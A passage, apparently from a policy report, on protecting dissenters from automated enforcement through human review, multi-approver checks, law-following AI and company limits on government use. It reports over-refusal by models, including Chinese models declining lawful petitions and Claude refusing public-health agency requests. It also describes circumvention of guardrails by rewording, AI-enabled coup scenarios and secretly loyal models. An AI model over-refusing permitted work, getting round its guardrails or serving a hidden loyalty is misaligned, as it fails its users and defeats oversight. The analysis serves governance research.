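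- **Ethical:** the system reasons from the wrong moral principles, for instance by counting the councillors' hurt feelings but not the public's interest in criticising them.
- **Epistemological:** it lacks relevant facts or has them wrong, perhaps because nobody told it that the councillors had just raised their own pay.
- **Explainable:** it can't show how it reached its judgement.
- **Empirical:** its judgements have bad or unintended results in practice, such as residents no longer reporting corruption.
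- **Evaluative:** people can't give it feedback, intervene or override it.

The ethical ground is the most useful to dissenters because it lets them challenge the values behind the rule, which the appeals described so far mostly do not address. Aijaz allows challenges based on an action's consequences, on duty or on virtue, but the challenge based on duty is limited because Aijaz treats the law as an expression of a community's moral beliefs. By that standard, a machine that faithfully enforced an unjust ordinance would be doing its duty. The woman would do better to argue from consequences, by showing how a town is affected when its residents are afraid to insult their council.

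Aijaz acknowledges that outsiders usually challenge such a system only after its release, when it may already have made millions of decisions about individuals, and that several of the grounds assume a clear legal route. The framework also includes a timeline so developers can expect objections, or raise them themselves, while still designing the product. A city could make this a condition of purchase. It would publish the moral principles it wanted the system to apply, let residents object anonymously, and have an outside panel answer the objections before anyone was fined.

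## Human review and override

Unlike an appeal, human review doesn't require a complaint, because an employee checks the software's decisions as a normal part of the job. Governments that automate sensitive decisions often promise that a person will stay in control. How well this protects dissenters depends on that person's powers and employer.

### Approving, intervening and shutting down

Human override is a person's power to stop, change or reverse an automated system's decisions. An employee can hold this power in different positions, and it matters what happens when she does nothing.

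| Position | What she does in the city with the ordinance against degrading speech | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approver ("in the loop") | Confirms each fine before the system sends it | No fine goes out |
| Supervisor ("on the loop") | Watches a list of fines and may cancel any of them | Every fine goes out |
| Controller | Can switch the whole system off | The system keeps running |

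*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper on human oversight, traces the "human in the loop" to several fields. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent unintended harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, it was to authorise serious actions, and in machine learning, it was to give feedback that helped train the model. A city could combine these roles, so that each fine an employee approved would also help train the classifier that flags violations.

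If an AI system flags a woman's placard for a fine, requiring an employee to approve the fine gives her the most protection, at least in principle. But an employee who has to review 4,000 fines in a 35-hour week has about half a minute for each. A supervisor can concentrate on the doubtful cases, but has to notice them first. Shutting the system off over a single placard would stop every other fine as well. A shutdown would be more useful if the system suddenly started flagging every sign at a demonstration.

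### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal duty to provide human oversight is in the EU's AI Act. The current text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. These duties begin in December 2027 for police and biometric systems.

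*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. A city could therefore comply by appointing a supervisor who rarely cancels anything.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, or over-reliance on the software. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that awareness is enough. The bias also depends on working conditions that the provider doesn't control. A city that expected its reviewers to clear 115 fines an hour would encourage them to click "approve" however clear the software's warnings were.

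Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove, because a court would need to know what the right decision was. Proving it is especially hard under the ordinance, because there is no independent measure of whether the word "parasites" is degrading.

As an extra check on facial recognition, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The check might have spared Angela Lipps, the woman jailed in North Dakota's fraud case, if American law had required it. It would not have helped Nikolay Glukhin, because two honest officers would have confirmed that he was the man with the cardboard figure.

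One stated purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to protect fundamental rights, so a reviewer who cancelled the placard fine to protect free expression could argue that she was doing her job. But the article does not require her to cancel it, and it does not protect her from her manager if she does.

### Why researchers came to doubt human review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assumed that people can reliably oversee algorithms, but Green concluded that most of the evidence then available contradicted this.

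An agency can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. Giving that person real discretion helps less than expected, because people tend to follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrode risk assessment tools more freely, but often to jail people the tools had recommended releasing. None of the policies that required "meaningful" involvement defined the term. In some experiments, explaining a recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

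Later experiments also cast doubt on human review. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Everyone received a prediction from a statistical model or another person, and 184 of them could adjust it. They adjusted 60 per cent of the least accurate quarter of predictions, compared with 64 per cent of those with smaller errors, and made smaller changes when they did. Their final answers missed the pupil's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for people who could not adjust the predictions.

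The loss of accuracy was small, and the participants were students guessing test scores, not trained officials. But a reviewer is supposed to catch the worst mistakes, and these participants were slightly less likely to change them. They saw only the same nine facts about each pupil as the model did, so they had no way to tell when a pupil had done surprisingly badly for his profile.

Professionals can also fail to correct biased or mistaken AI advice. In a study by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. They report that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. A fairer system reduced gender bias in participants' decisions, but their own prejudices still affected the results. *Doctrine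 as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Human review can also shift blame from a system's makers and buyers to its operators. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although, according to Green, he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective was disciplined, and the people who had bought the system could claim that their staff had let them down.

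### When people improved on the software

Field experiments with professionals have since produced better results. In *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), teams of about five social workers in a Colorado county discussed reports of child abuse or neglect and had to decide unanimously which to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to be taken into foster care within two years.

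The trial covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent without increasing the overall rate of investigations. A broader index of harm also fell modestly. The workers looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was available, but they didn't follow it mechanically.

This shows that software can help people. It is harder to tell whether people also improved on the software, because the law would not have let an algorithm decide alone and the trial had no group in which it did. Grimon and Mills estimated that workers with the score would probably have done better than the algorithm alone. One likely reason is that the algorithm relied mainly on the family's history and did not use the latest caller's report, which the workers had.

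College admissions officers also seem to have kept their independence. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two similarly accurate models that predicted whether a selective American university would admit an applicant. Across 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The two models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, so chance determined whether officers saw the higher or lower score for those applicants.

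When officers saw the higher score, an applicant's chance of admission rose by 0.42 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the results are also compatible with an effect of about one percentage point, which would be sizeable because only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in. The officers also read recommendation letters that were not included in the models' input. The study shows that an arbitrary difference in scores rarely changed the officers' decisions, but it doesn't show that those decisions were right.

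*Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI and judges, reports that judges followed one risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and that some judges outperformed an algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. Lee and colleagues describe call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose decisions narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent.

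Reviewers seem to do best when they have relevant information that the software lacks and time to think about it. A city employee who sees only a cropped photograph and the software's score of 0.86 can add very little. An employee who watches the whole video might learn that the woman in it was answering a councillor who had just insulted her. It may also help if the employee writes down her own view before the score appears. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports experiments in which the timing of the AI's assessment had an important effect on people's decisions.

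### Refusing to impose a correct fine

These results only partly show whether human review would help dissenters. Social workers and their agency both want fewer injured children, so a researcher can judge whether human review helped by counting injuries. The woman outside the town hall and the councillors share no such goal. Her fine is correct under the ordinance because she held the placard and it scored above the cut-off, so she needs a reviewer who recognizes this and still refuses to issue the fine.

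A researcher measuring accuracy would count that refusal as a mistake. Green makes the related point that even perfect overseers could not fix systems that violate rights or expand surveillance, and that good oversight might make it harder to argue that the government should not use them at all.

Albert and Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, want human oversight to act as the machine's conscience as well as correct its errors. They note that people routinely show mercy and that the law leaves judges room for it. Such oversight is closer to what dissenters need. But Albert and Brown define the conscience's task as keeping the machine within laws and social norms. The ordinance is a law, so a conscientious reviewer might conclude that she has to enforce it.

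Officials sometimes override software for reasons other than accuracy, and this doesn't always help the person affected. According to Lee and colleagues, judges in Virginia were lenient towards young defendants with high risk scores. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended default and imposed harsher bail conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. A reviewer who dislikes the placard could likewise look for something else to charge the woman with. The city could reduce this risk by letting reviewers cancel fines but not add or increase them.

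The reviewer also has a reason to approve the software's fines, because the councillors' administration pays her and records how often she disagrees with the software. If she cancels ten times as many fines as her colleagues, and most of those fines are for insulting councillors, her manager will notice. Some officials refuse orders despite the risk, but a safeguard that needs reviewers to be that brave will fail in most offices.

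Some rules designed to improve accuracy make refusal even harder. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This may prevent careless decisions in child protection, but in the city, reviewers would need only one click to approve a fine and a memo and a supervisor's approval to cancel it. For fines that affect political speech, the city should reverse this and require a written reason for every approval.

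An outside body could also appoint reviewers for fixed terms and assign their cases at random, so the city could not send its critics' cases to the most compliant reviewers. A careless city might accept this arrangement, but councillors who passed the ordinance to silence critics would have little reason to.

### Approval before adoption

Green proposes that governments scrutinize whether to use an algorithm at all, rather than rely on someone to check each decision. Under this approach, which Green calls institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. Green would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would have to assess how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that purpose.

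These two assessments determine how much the software may do. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the software may make most of the decision. If it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should make it without the software. In the other cases, people should keep the decision unless research shows that the software helps them.

An agency that relies on human review would also have to show that the review works. It would test the review process in a laboratory, first with ordinary people and then with the officials who would use it, and keep monitoring it after adoption. The Colorado trial provides the sort of evidence Green wanted, although the researchers collected it while the tool was in use.

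The agency would then publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. A department must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council must discuss it at a public meeting.

This would be a real obstacle for the city. Deciding whether a remark is "degrading" takes a lot of judgement, so under Green's scheme people would make most or all of these decisions, even if the classifier were excellent. The check also comes before the first fine, and one public decision is easier to scrutinise than 4,000 fines a week.

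However, the elected body in Cambridge is the city council, and the woman in the example is criticising its councillors. Council approval would restrain a police department that bought cameras without asking, but not a council that wanted them. For rules about criticism of officials, approval should come from someone the officials don't control, such as a regional assembly or voters in a referendum.

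### Separate bodies for separate steps

Another way to divide control is to give each step of enforcement to a different body. One agency could run the cameras and a separate registry could hold the names, with neither able to see the other's data. A prosecutor would have to ask the registry to identify a speaker, and a tribunal would decide whether to fine the speaker. An official who wanted a list of people at a residents' meeting would then need help from at least two organisations, and each would have a record of the request.

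When one organisation requests a search and another carries it out, the second must have the right to refuse. Hungary's police had to ask another state body to compare facial images, but no judge had to approve the search, so nobody had an independent say in whether it was justified. Iran's suspended hijab law would have gone further by opening other organisations' records to the police.

Dividing enforcement among separate bodies can also make it easier for each to avoid responsibility. The camera agency can say that it only recorded the placard, the registry that it only supplied a name, and the tribunal that it only applied the ordinance. To prevent this, the law could require each body to check for itself whether each request is legal and to publish how many it refuses. These checks would slow legitimate investigations, so they make more sense for offenses such as insults than for urgent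 cases such as kidnappings.

### The arithmetic of several approvers

A simpler option is to require several people to authorise the most powerful uses, such as searching for every face at a demonstration. For example, if five approvers each have a 30% chance of refusing an improper order, and a single refusal blocks it, the chance that all five approve is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, provided they decide independently. If they would all make the same decision, the chance of approval is 70%, the same as with one approver.

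The approvers will also make mistakes about proper orders. The table assumes that each wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them.

| Arrangement | Improper orders that pass | Proper orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 70% | 95% |
| Five independent approvers, all must agree | 17% | 77% |
| Five independent approvers, four must agree | 53% | 98% |
| Five approvers who always think alike | 70% | 95% |
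| Five independent approvers, any one is enough | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

Requiring unanimity blocks most improper orders but also nearly a quarter of proper ones, which could include an urgent search for a missing child. Letting four out of five decide solves that problem but allows more than half of the improper orders through. A legislature might therefore require unanimity for searches at protests and use a quicker procedure for threats to life.

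Repeated requests weaken any of these arrangements. If five independent approvers consider an improper order afresh each time it is submitted, the chance that it eventually passes rises from 17 per cent with one submission to 42 per cent with three. Hungary's police did something similar when they issued new bans on the same march after losing in court. A refusal should therefore stand for a fixed period unless the facts change.

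Real approvers will fall between complete independence and complete agreement. If the five share a single judgement in half of all cases and decide separately in the rest, an improper order passes 43 per cent of the time. Discussion can make their judgements more alike. The Colorado teams probably benefited from talking, because each member could contribute information about the family. But when approvers are deciding whether to defy a superior, a senior member who speaks first may settle the question for everyone. Approvers could record their votes privately before they discuss the order.

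### Loyal appointees, copied models and rival suppliers

A government that picks all five approvers can undermine the arrangement by choosing people who think alike or who seldom refuse. If each loyal appointee would refuse an improper order only 2 per cent of the time, such an order would pass about 90 per cent of the time even if the five decided independently, and adding more loyalists would help very little.

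Having different institutions choose the approvers would help more. A court could appoint one, the opposition another and the bar association a third, so a government would have to win over several institutions to be sure of approval. This would stop most officials who exceed their powers. A government with enough votes could still change the appointment rules, much as Orbán's party changed the retirement age for judges, but it would have to do so publicly.

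AI systems can review thousands of orders an hour, which may make them attractive as extra approvers. However, five copies of one model have the same training and are likely to share the same blind spots, much like five people who think alike. If the model's training leads it to approve an improper order 70 per cent of the time, requiring five copies to approve the order will not cut that figure to 17 per cent, as requiring five independent reviewers would. Random variation may make the copies disagree over borderline cases, but an official can get around this by trying different wordings on a private copy until one is approved.

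Models from different suppliers would probably differ more, but disagreement does not prove that they are independent in the way dissenters need. The two admissions models gave different scores to most applicants, but both were trained on the same university's past decisions, so neither had a basis for questioning its standards. Two speech classifiers could likewise score the placard at 0.86 and 0.83 and both recommend a fine. To get a real second opinion, the city would need a model trained or instructed to assess whether the fine itself was justified.

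The contract also determines whether having more suppliers makes an improper order easier or harder to block. It is easier if every supplier must approve the order, and harder if the city can use any supplier willing to carry it out. In the second case, if five suppliers each independently refused an improper order 30 per cent of the time, all five would refuse it only about once in 400 attempts.

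## Officials and AI systems that refuse orders

Approvers and reviewers have a formal right to say no, but officials without that right sometimes refuse too, and rulers have always had to allow for it. A president who wants a crowd arrested needs officers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom may refuse, delay, do the job badly or call a journalist.

### How soldiers slowed martial law in South Korea

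On the evening of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, saying he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces". A military decree banned political activity, including protests, and put the press under military control. Troops and police went to the parliament building, where members were gathering to vote the declaration down. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that his superior had ordered him to drag the members out. Cho said he had told the units following him to wait on the far side of a bridge. Soon after midnight, parliament voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

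Forethought thinks the commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe. South Korea's Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, attributed parliament's quick vote partly to citizens' resistance and partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively. Slow compliance is harder to punish than open defiance, and soldiers and police only had to delay for a few hours that night.

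Officials' ability to refuse orders often fails as a safeguard. In January 2026 enough of Iran's security forces obeyed orders to kill thousands of protesters. Officials also refuse for bad reasons, as many in the American South did when courts told them to integrate schools. People are more likely to defy a shocking order than a routine one. A clerk who would refuse to drag a politician out of parliament may approve a 200-euro fine for a placard without much thought.

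### How AI staff could remove the check

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could free rulers from depending on other people. Even a dictator has to earn and keep the loyalty of soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems outperformed human experts and could also control robots, a leader could replace these people with systems trained to obey only him.

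Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect such loyalty by default, because many people will insist that government systems follow the law. But they give several reasons this pressure might fail. Leaders already have authority over the institutions that buy the systems. It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do when laws, orders and ethical norms conflict, and a government at war may deploy one before anyone has decided. In one of their scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch with minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, and the courts let the project go ahead. The resignations would help him by emptying posts he wanted to automate.

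The argument is mainly about coups, and it assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Suppressing dissent requires less capable AI than a coup does. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would make it easier to enforce neglected laws selectively against opponents. The city that fines people for "degrading" speech only has to replace the people who review flagged remarks, look up names and approve fines, not soldiers, and current AI agents can do much of that work.

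Suppose a city employs 40 officials, any of whom might object to an improper order or leak it, and replaces them with copies of one AI model. The copies would mostly make the same decisions, so an obedient model would remove the check the officials provided, while a model that reliably refused improper orders could be a stronger check than they were.

### An AI system that refuses illegal orders

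*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed building that kind of refusal into AI agents. A law-following AI is designed to refuse instructions that would break the law, even when they come from the person it serves. The paper contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so would benefit the person it serves and it expects to get away with it. The idea has since attracted a wider group of scholars, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists 32 contributors.

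Fear of prison or a lawsuit deters many human officials from breaking the law. O'Keefe and colleagues use an invented case to show what happens without that fear. A prisoner says something disrespectful to a guard. To make an example of the prisoner, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops his daily medicine, and losing the medicine permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under American civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, that law would not apply, because the system is not a "person". In a state that can't be sued directly, he would get nothing. An AI system that followed the law would have refused to forge the note.

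Older proposals for law-abiding machines relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead expect an AI agent to read statutes and past cases, keep track of changes, and consult human lawyers when the answer is unclear. The agent could decide by its own legal reasoning, but it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which would keep it closer to an accepted human authority. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, such as the chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. Predicting rulings would also help little with the many rules on government conduct that never come before a court.

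A councillor in the city might tell the system to identify everyone who attended a residents' meeting. The system would refuse, because the ordinance only allows it to identify people whose remarks score above 0.8. It would also refuse to invent a remark, or to issue fines after a judge had suspended the ordinance. A well-designed system might be better than a clerk at refusing unlawful orders, because it would have no job to lose and could check the law every time.

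O'Keefe and colleagues don't want AI agents to obey every law perfectly. They think the constitution, the core of criminal law and basic rules on injuring others matter much more than minor regulations, and they would consider letting an agent take some legal risk. They cite Custers's argument that legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

Legislatures would have to impose the requirement. Immunity rules often protect American officials from lawsuits, so O'Keefe and colleagues want agencies to test an AI agent before using it in a sensitive role, and to reject it if it doesn't reliably follow the law. Courts could also cancel directives issued by agents that fail this standard. Forethought proposes putting similar rules in government contracts and in model specs, the documents where developers describe how their models should behave.

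Forethought warns that somebody could give a model a secret loyalty to a person or group, so that it followed the law during testing but served them afterwards. Forethought therefore wants outside auditors to examine the model's training data and internal workings as well as its answers.

The law itself may also be in dispute. An American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If the department's lawyers declared a search of protesters legal, a law-following agent might have to accept their view. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether it would. If the agent must accept every such interpretation, the president can remove the safeguard by issuing a memo. A law that let the agent rely on court rulings instead would give judges great power, since one ruling could change how every government system behaved.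 O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having a randomly selected panel of judges hear these disputes first.

### When the repressive rule is the law

The woman with the placard has a more basic problem, because she objects to the ordinance itself. The city council passed it by the proper procedure, and her placard scored above the cut-off, so a system that followed the ordinance would fine her. The system would correct errors in applying the ordinance and refuse officials who exceeded their powers, but it would reject her objection. A human clerk can refuse to send the fine simply because the clerk thinks it is wrong.

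O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a footnote that the law sometimes compels people to act immorally. They still prefer the law to a developer's moral values as the main constraint on AI agents, though not necessarily the only one, because elected legislatures make the law, people broadly agree on where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about it. AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group, and many people would object to being governed by their opinions. This argument is good in a democracy, but it gives an AI system in Iran very little reason to enforce compulsory veiling.

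*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a 2026 paper on using law to guide AI behaviour, holds that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. It considers international human rights law as one standard a system could follow where a country's own laws violate it.

On this view, a system can refuse to enforce an unjust statute and still follow the law, because constitutions and treaties are law too. The city's system could find that fining someone for calling councillors parasites violates the European Convention on Human Rights. It would then refuse to send the fine for the same kind of reason it refused the unauthorised search.

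But then the system is deciding which statutes are valid, which is normally a judge's job. Suppose the Hungarian police had used a law-following system to process fines after the banned Budapest march of June 2025. Hungary's laws and amended constitution supported the fines, and its supreme court had upheld some Pride bans, but the European Court of Human Rights had already condemned a similar Russian law. A system that predicted the supreme court's ruling would probably have issued the fines, while one that predicted a European court's ruling might well have refused. Somebody has to choose which court the system should follow, and a government that buys the system will prefer its own courts.

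A mistake by an AI system could also spread further than one by an official. A clerk who wrongly believes that a statute is invalid affects only the cases on her desk, and a colleague can take them over. If every copy of a model reaches the same conclusion, the statute goes unenforced across the country without a hearing. That might be welcome for a law against insulting councillors, but the same kind of reasoning could suspend a tax or a law against threats. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* acknowledges that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow carries many risks.

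German courts faced the same question about humans after reunification, when they convicted former East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape. The courts rejected the defence that East German law allowed the shootings. They drew on the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who argued after the Second World War that a statute loses its force when its injustice becomes intolerable. An AI system could apply a similarly high threshold without second-guessing every statute. It would refuse to help shoot demonstrators, and perhaps to help flog a singer. But it would still send the woman her fine, and automated enforcement will mostly produce small penalties like hers.

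A better rule for small penalties would be for the system to hold the fine and refer the question to a court if it found a serious conflict between the ordinance and a higher law. A judge would still decide whether the ordinance was valid. Pausing would be a poor rule for a system that pays benefits or answers emergency calls, where doing nothing can hurt people. The rule also requires an independent court, and an Iranian court would probably tell the system to issue the fine.

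Requiring private citizens' AI systems to follow the law could make dissent harder. Hungary's 2025 law made it a crime to organise a banned march, so a law-following assistant there might refuse to help an organiser recruit stewards or plan a safe route. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest when the agents exercise government power, and they are unsure about other uses. To protect dissent, a legislature should apply the requirement to the state's AI agents and let citizens' assistants help with peaceful disobedience.

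### What current models refuse

Developers already train AI models to decline some requests, and often add filters that block others. Two studies from 2026 show that these restrictions, called guardrails, work unevenly. One study tested requests a citizen might make, and the other tested requests that would help with surveillance.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models: four American, four Chinese, and two small ones that anyone can download. They wrote 216 requests from ordinary citizens about 18 political topics, all involving lawful and peaceful activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The requests also varied in whether the citizen supported or opposed the government, and whether they wanted to organise other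 people or just research and write something alone.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place | Organising others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small downloadable | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The table gives the share of English-language requests that each group explicitly refused. The same Chinese models were much more willing to help when the setting changed, so general caution can't explain the 86 per cent refusal rate. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the petition was set in Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

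Even when the citizen supported the government, the Chinese models refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise that support, compared with 23.6 per cent of requests only to express it. This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but suppressed posts that might bring people together. The models were less tolerant of criticism than those censors, refusing about 42 per cent of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone. Three of the four models could usually tell criticism from mobilisation when the researchers asked them to classify the requests, so confusing the two does not explain those models' refusals.

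Counting refusals can also understate the problem. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and those about other countries shrank considerably. But 23 per cent of the answers to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing it, compared with about 2 per cent in English. A user who gets a vague answer about official channels may not realise that the model withheld anything.

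The study does not prove that Chinese regulation caused these refusals. The models also differ in training data and developers' choices, and the American models, too, refused more often when a request concerned China. A broader comparison of harmful requests found no statistically clear sign that Chinese models as a group were especially strict about politics. The evidence from changing only the place names is much stronger because it compares each model with itself.

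In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 with 110 requests for help with tasks that could aid surveillance, such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals and inferring private facts about them. Half the requests were in plain language, and half used techniques meant to get past the model's restrictions. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 others, or 73 of the 110 overall.

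ChatGPT helped with 12 of the 15 requests about physical surveillance systems but only 8 of the 18 about disinformation and censorship. Sometimes it declined and helped in the same answer. When asked about suppressing protests, for example, it said it could not assist and then described how a government might identify the organisers.

Hussain chose the requests to explore what the system could produce, so these figures don't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. One person made the main judgements about whether each answer helped, and two other AI models agreed with that person in 84.5 to 95.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model and its instructions. Many of the requests are hard to refuse because they also have legitimate uses. A city may want cameras to manage traffic, for example, and a technical question alone doesn't indicate whether the cameras will be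 used for that or for watching protesters.

Determined users can also get around guardrails. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, an automated search reworded requests for help with authoritarian political acts that the Chinese models had at first refused in English. The models eventually helped with 74.5 per cent of them. The result is preliminary, and Anthropic's and Google's models resisted much better. Still, a model's refusal may stop a careless employee but not an official with time and technical help. A government that holds its own copy of a model can also retrain it.

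### Who decides what a model refuses

Much the same technique can stop a police force from compiling a list of critics or stop those critics from organising a petition, so calling a model "safe" because it often refuses leaves it unclear whom the model protects. A refusal also usually hurts a citizen more than a government, because a ministry can hire programmers to do the work instead, while a pensioner planning her first petition may just give up.

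China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. According to Liu and colleagues, the measures require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. These categories are broad, and a company risks punishment for allowing too much but mostly just annoys its users by refusing too much. Liu and colleagues suggest this imbalance as one possible reason the models refused even solitary criticism.

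The restrictions may also reach people in other countries. A company can apply them through filters, which affect only its own service, or train them into the model, in which case every downloaded copy has them. A student in Berlin might then find that her assistant won't help with a petition about Chengdu. The experiments could not show which method the companies had used, but the study's two downloadable models, one of which was Chinese, also refused more requests about China, as a pair, than about other places.

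A US executive order of July 2025 sets a different kind of rule, requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order does not govern what companies offer the public, though a company that sells one model to everybody may adjust it for its largest customer. Forethought supports both requirements and wants them refined and written into law.

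The Chinese and American rules differ greatly in how much they restrict. China's protects the government from what citizens might do with a model. The American order, at least on its face, is meant to protect people from biased models. Neither requires a model to refuse an order to suppress dissent. The American order also lets the executive branch judge what counts as neutral, so if a model refused on human rights grounds to compile a list of protesters, one administration might consider the refusal principled and the next might consider it ideological. Companies can add their own limits by contract, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon.

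Liu and colleagues' method is a more objective way to check neutrality. An agency could give a model pairs of requests that differ only in the target, such as an insult to the mayor and the same insult to the opposition leader, and compare the results. The model would fail if it treated the mayor's critics more harshly. Outsiders could repeat the test and publish their findings, so the government would not be the only judge.

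The test would also need some fixed expectations, because a model could treat everyone equally and still suppress dissent. It could, for example, refuse to help anyone organise a protest, or fine people for insulting any politician. An assistant should help with a lawful petition regardless of whom it criticises, and a government system should refuse to search for people merely for signing one.

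## Limits set by AI companies on government use

A company that sells an AI model to a government can try to stop the government from using it against dissenters. It can prohibit this use in the contract, train the model to decline certain tasks, monitor how the government uses the model, or stop supplying it. How well each method works depends largely on whose computers run the model.

A lawsuit between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, produced an unusually detailed account of these methods. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what Anthropic could do once Claude was running on the department's systems.

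| Method | What it depends on | What Anthropic could do on the department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer keeps its promise, or the company finds out that it hasn't | Forbid certain uses on paper, without seeing how the department used Claude |
| Training | The model recognises a forbidden task | Shape each new version, which the department tested before using it |
| Monitoring | The company can see the customer's requests | Very little, because software scored the risk of each request but Anthropic could not read the scores |
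| Withdrawal | The company runs the model itself, or the customer needs the next version | Withhold future versions, but not switch off a copy it had delivered |

If the city with the ordinance against degrading speech sent its photographs of placards to a supplier's servers, the supplier could notice thousands arriving each week and close the account. The supplier would probably learn about the fines only from news reports if the city ran the model on its own machines. Monitoring also creates a risk for the people in the photographs, because the supplier may end up with a second copy of the city's list of critics.

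Training is the only method that still works where the company can't see how its model is used, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

### How the contract broke down

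American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a version for national security work. That July it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to 200 million dollars. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that fire without human involvement.

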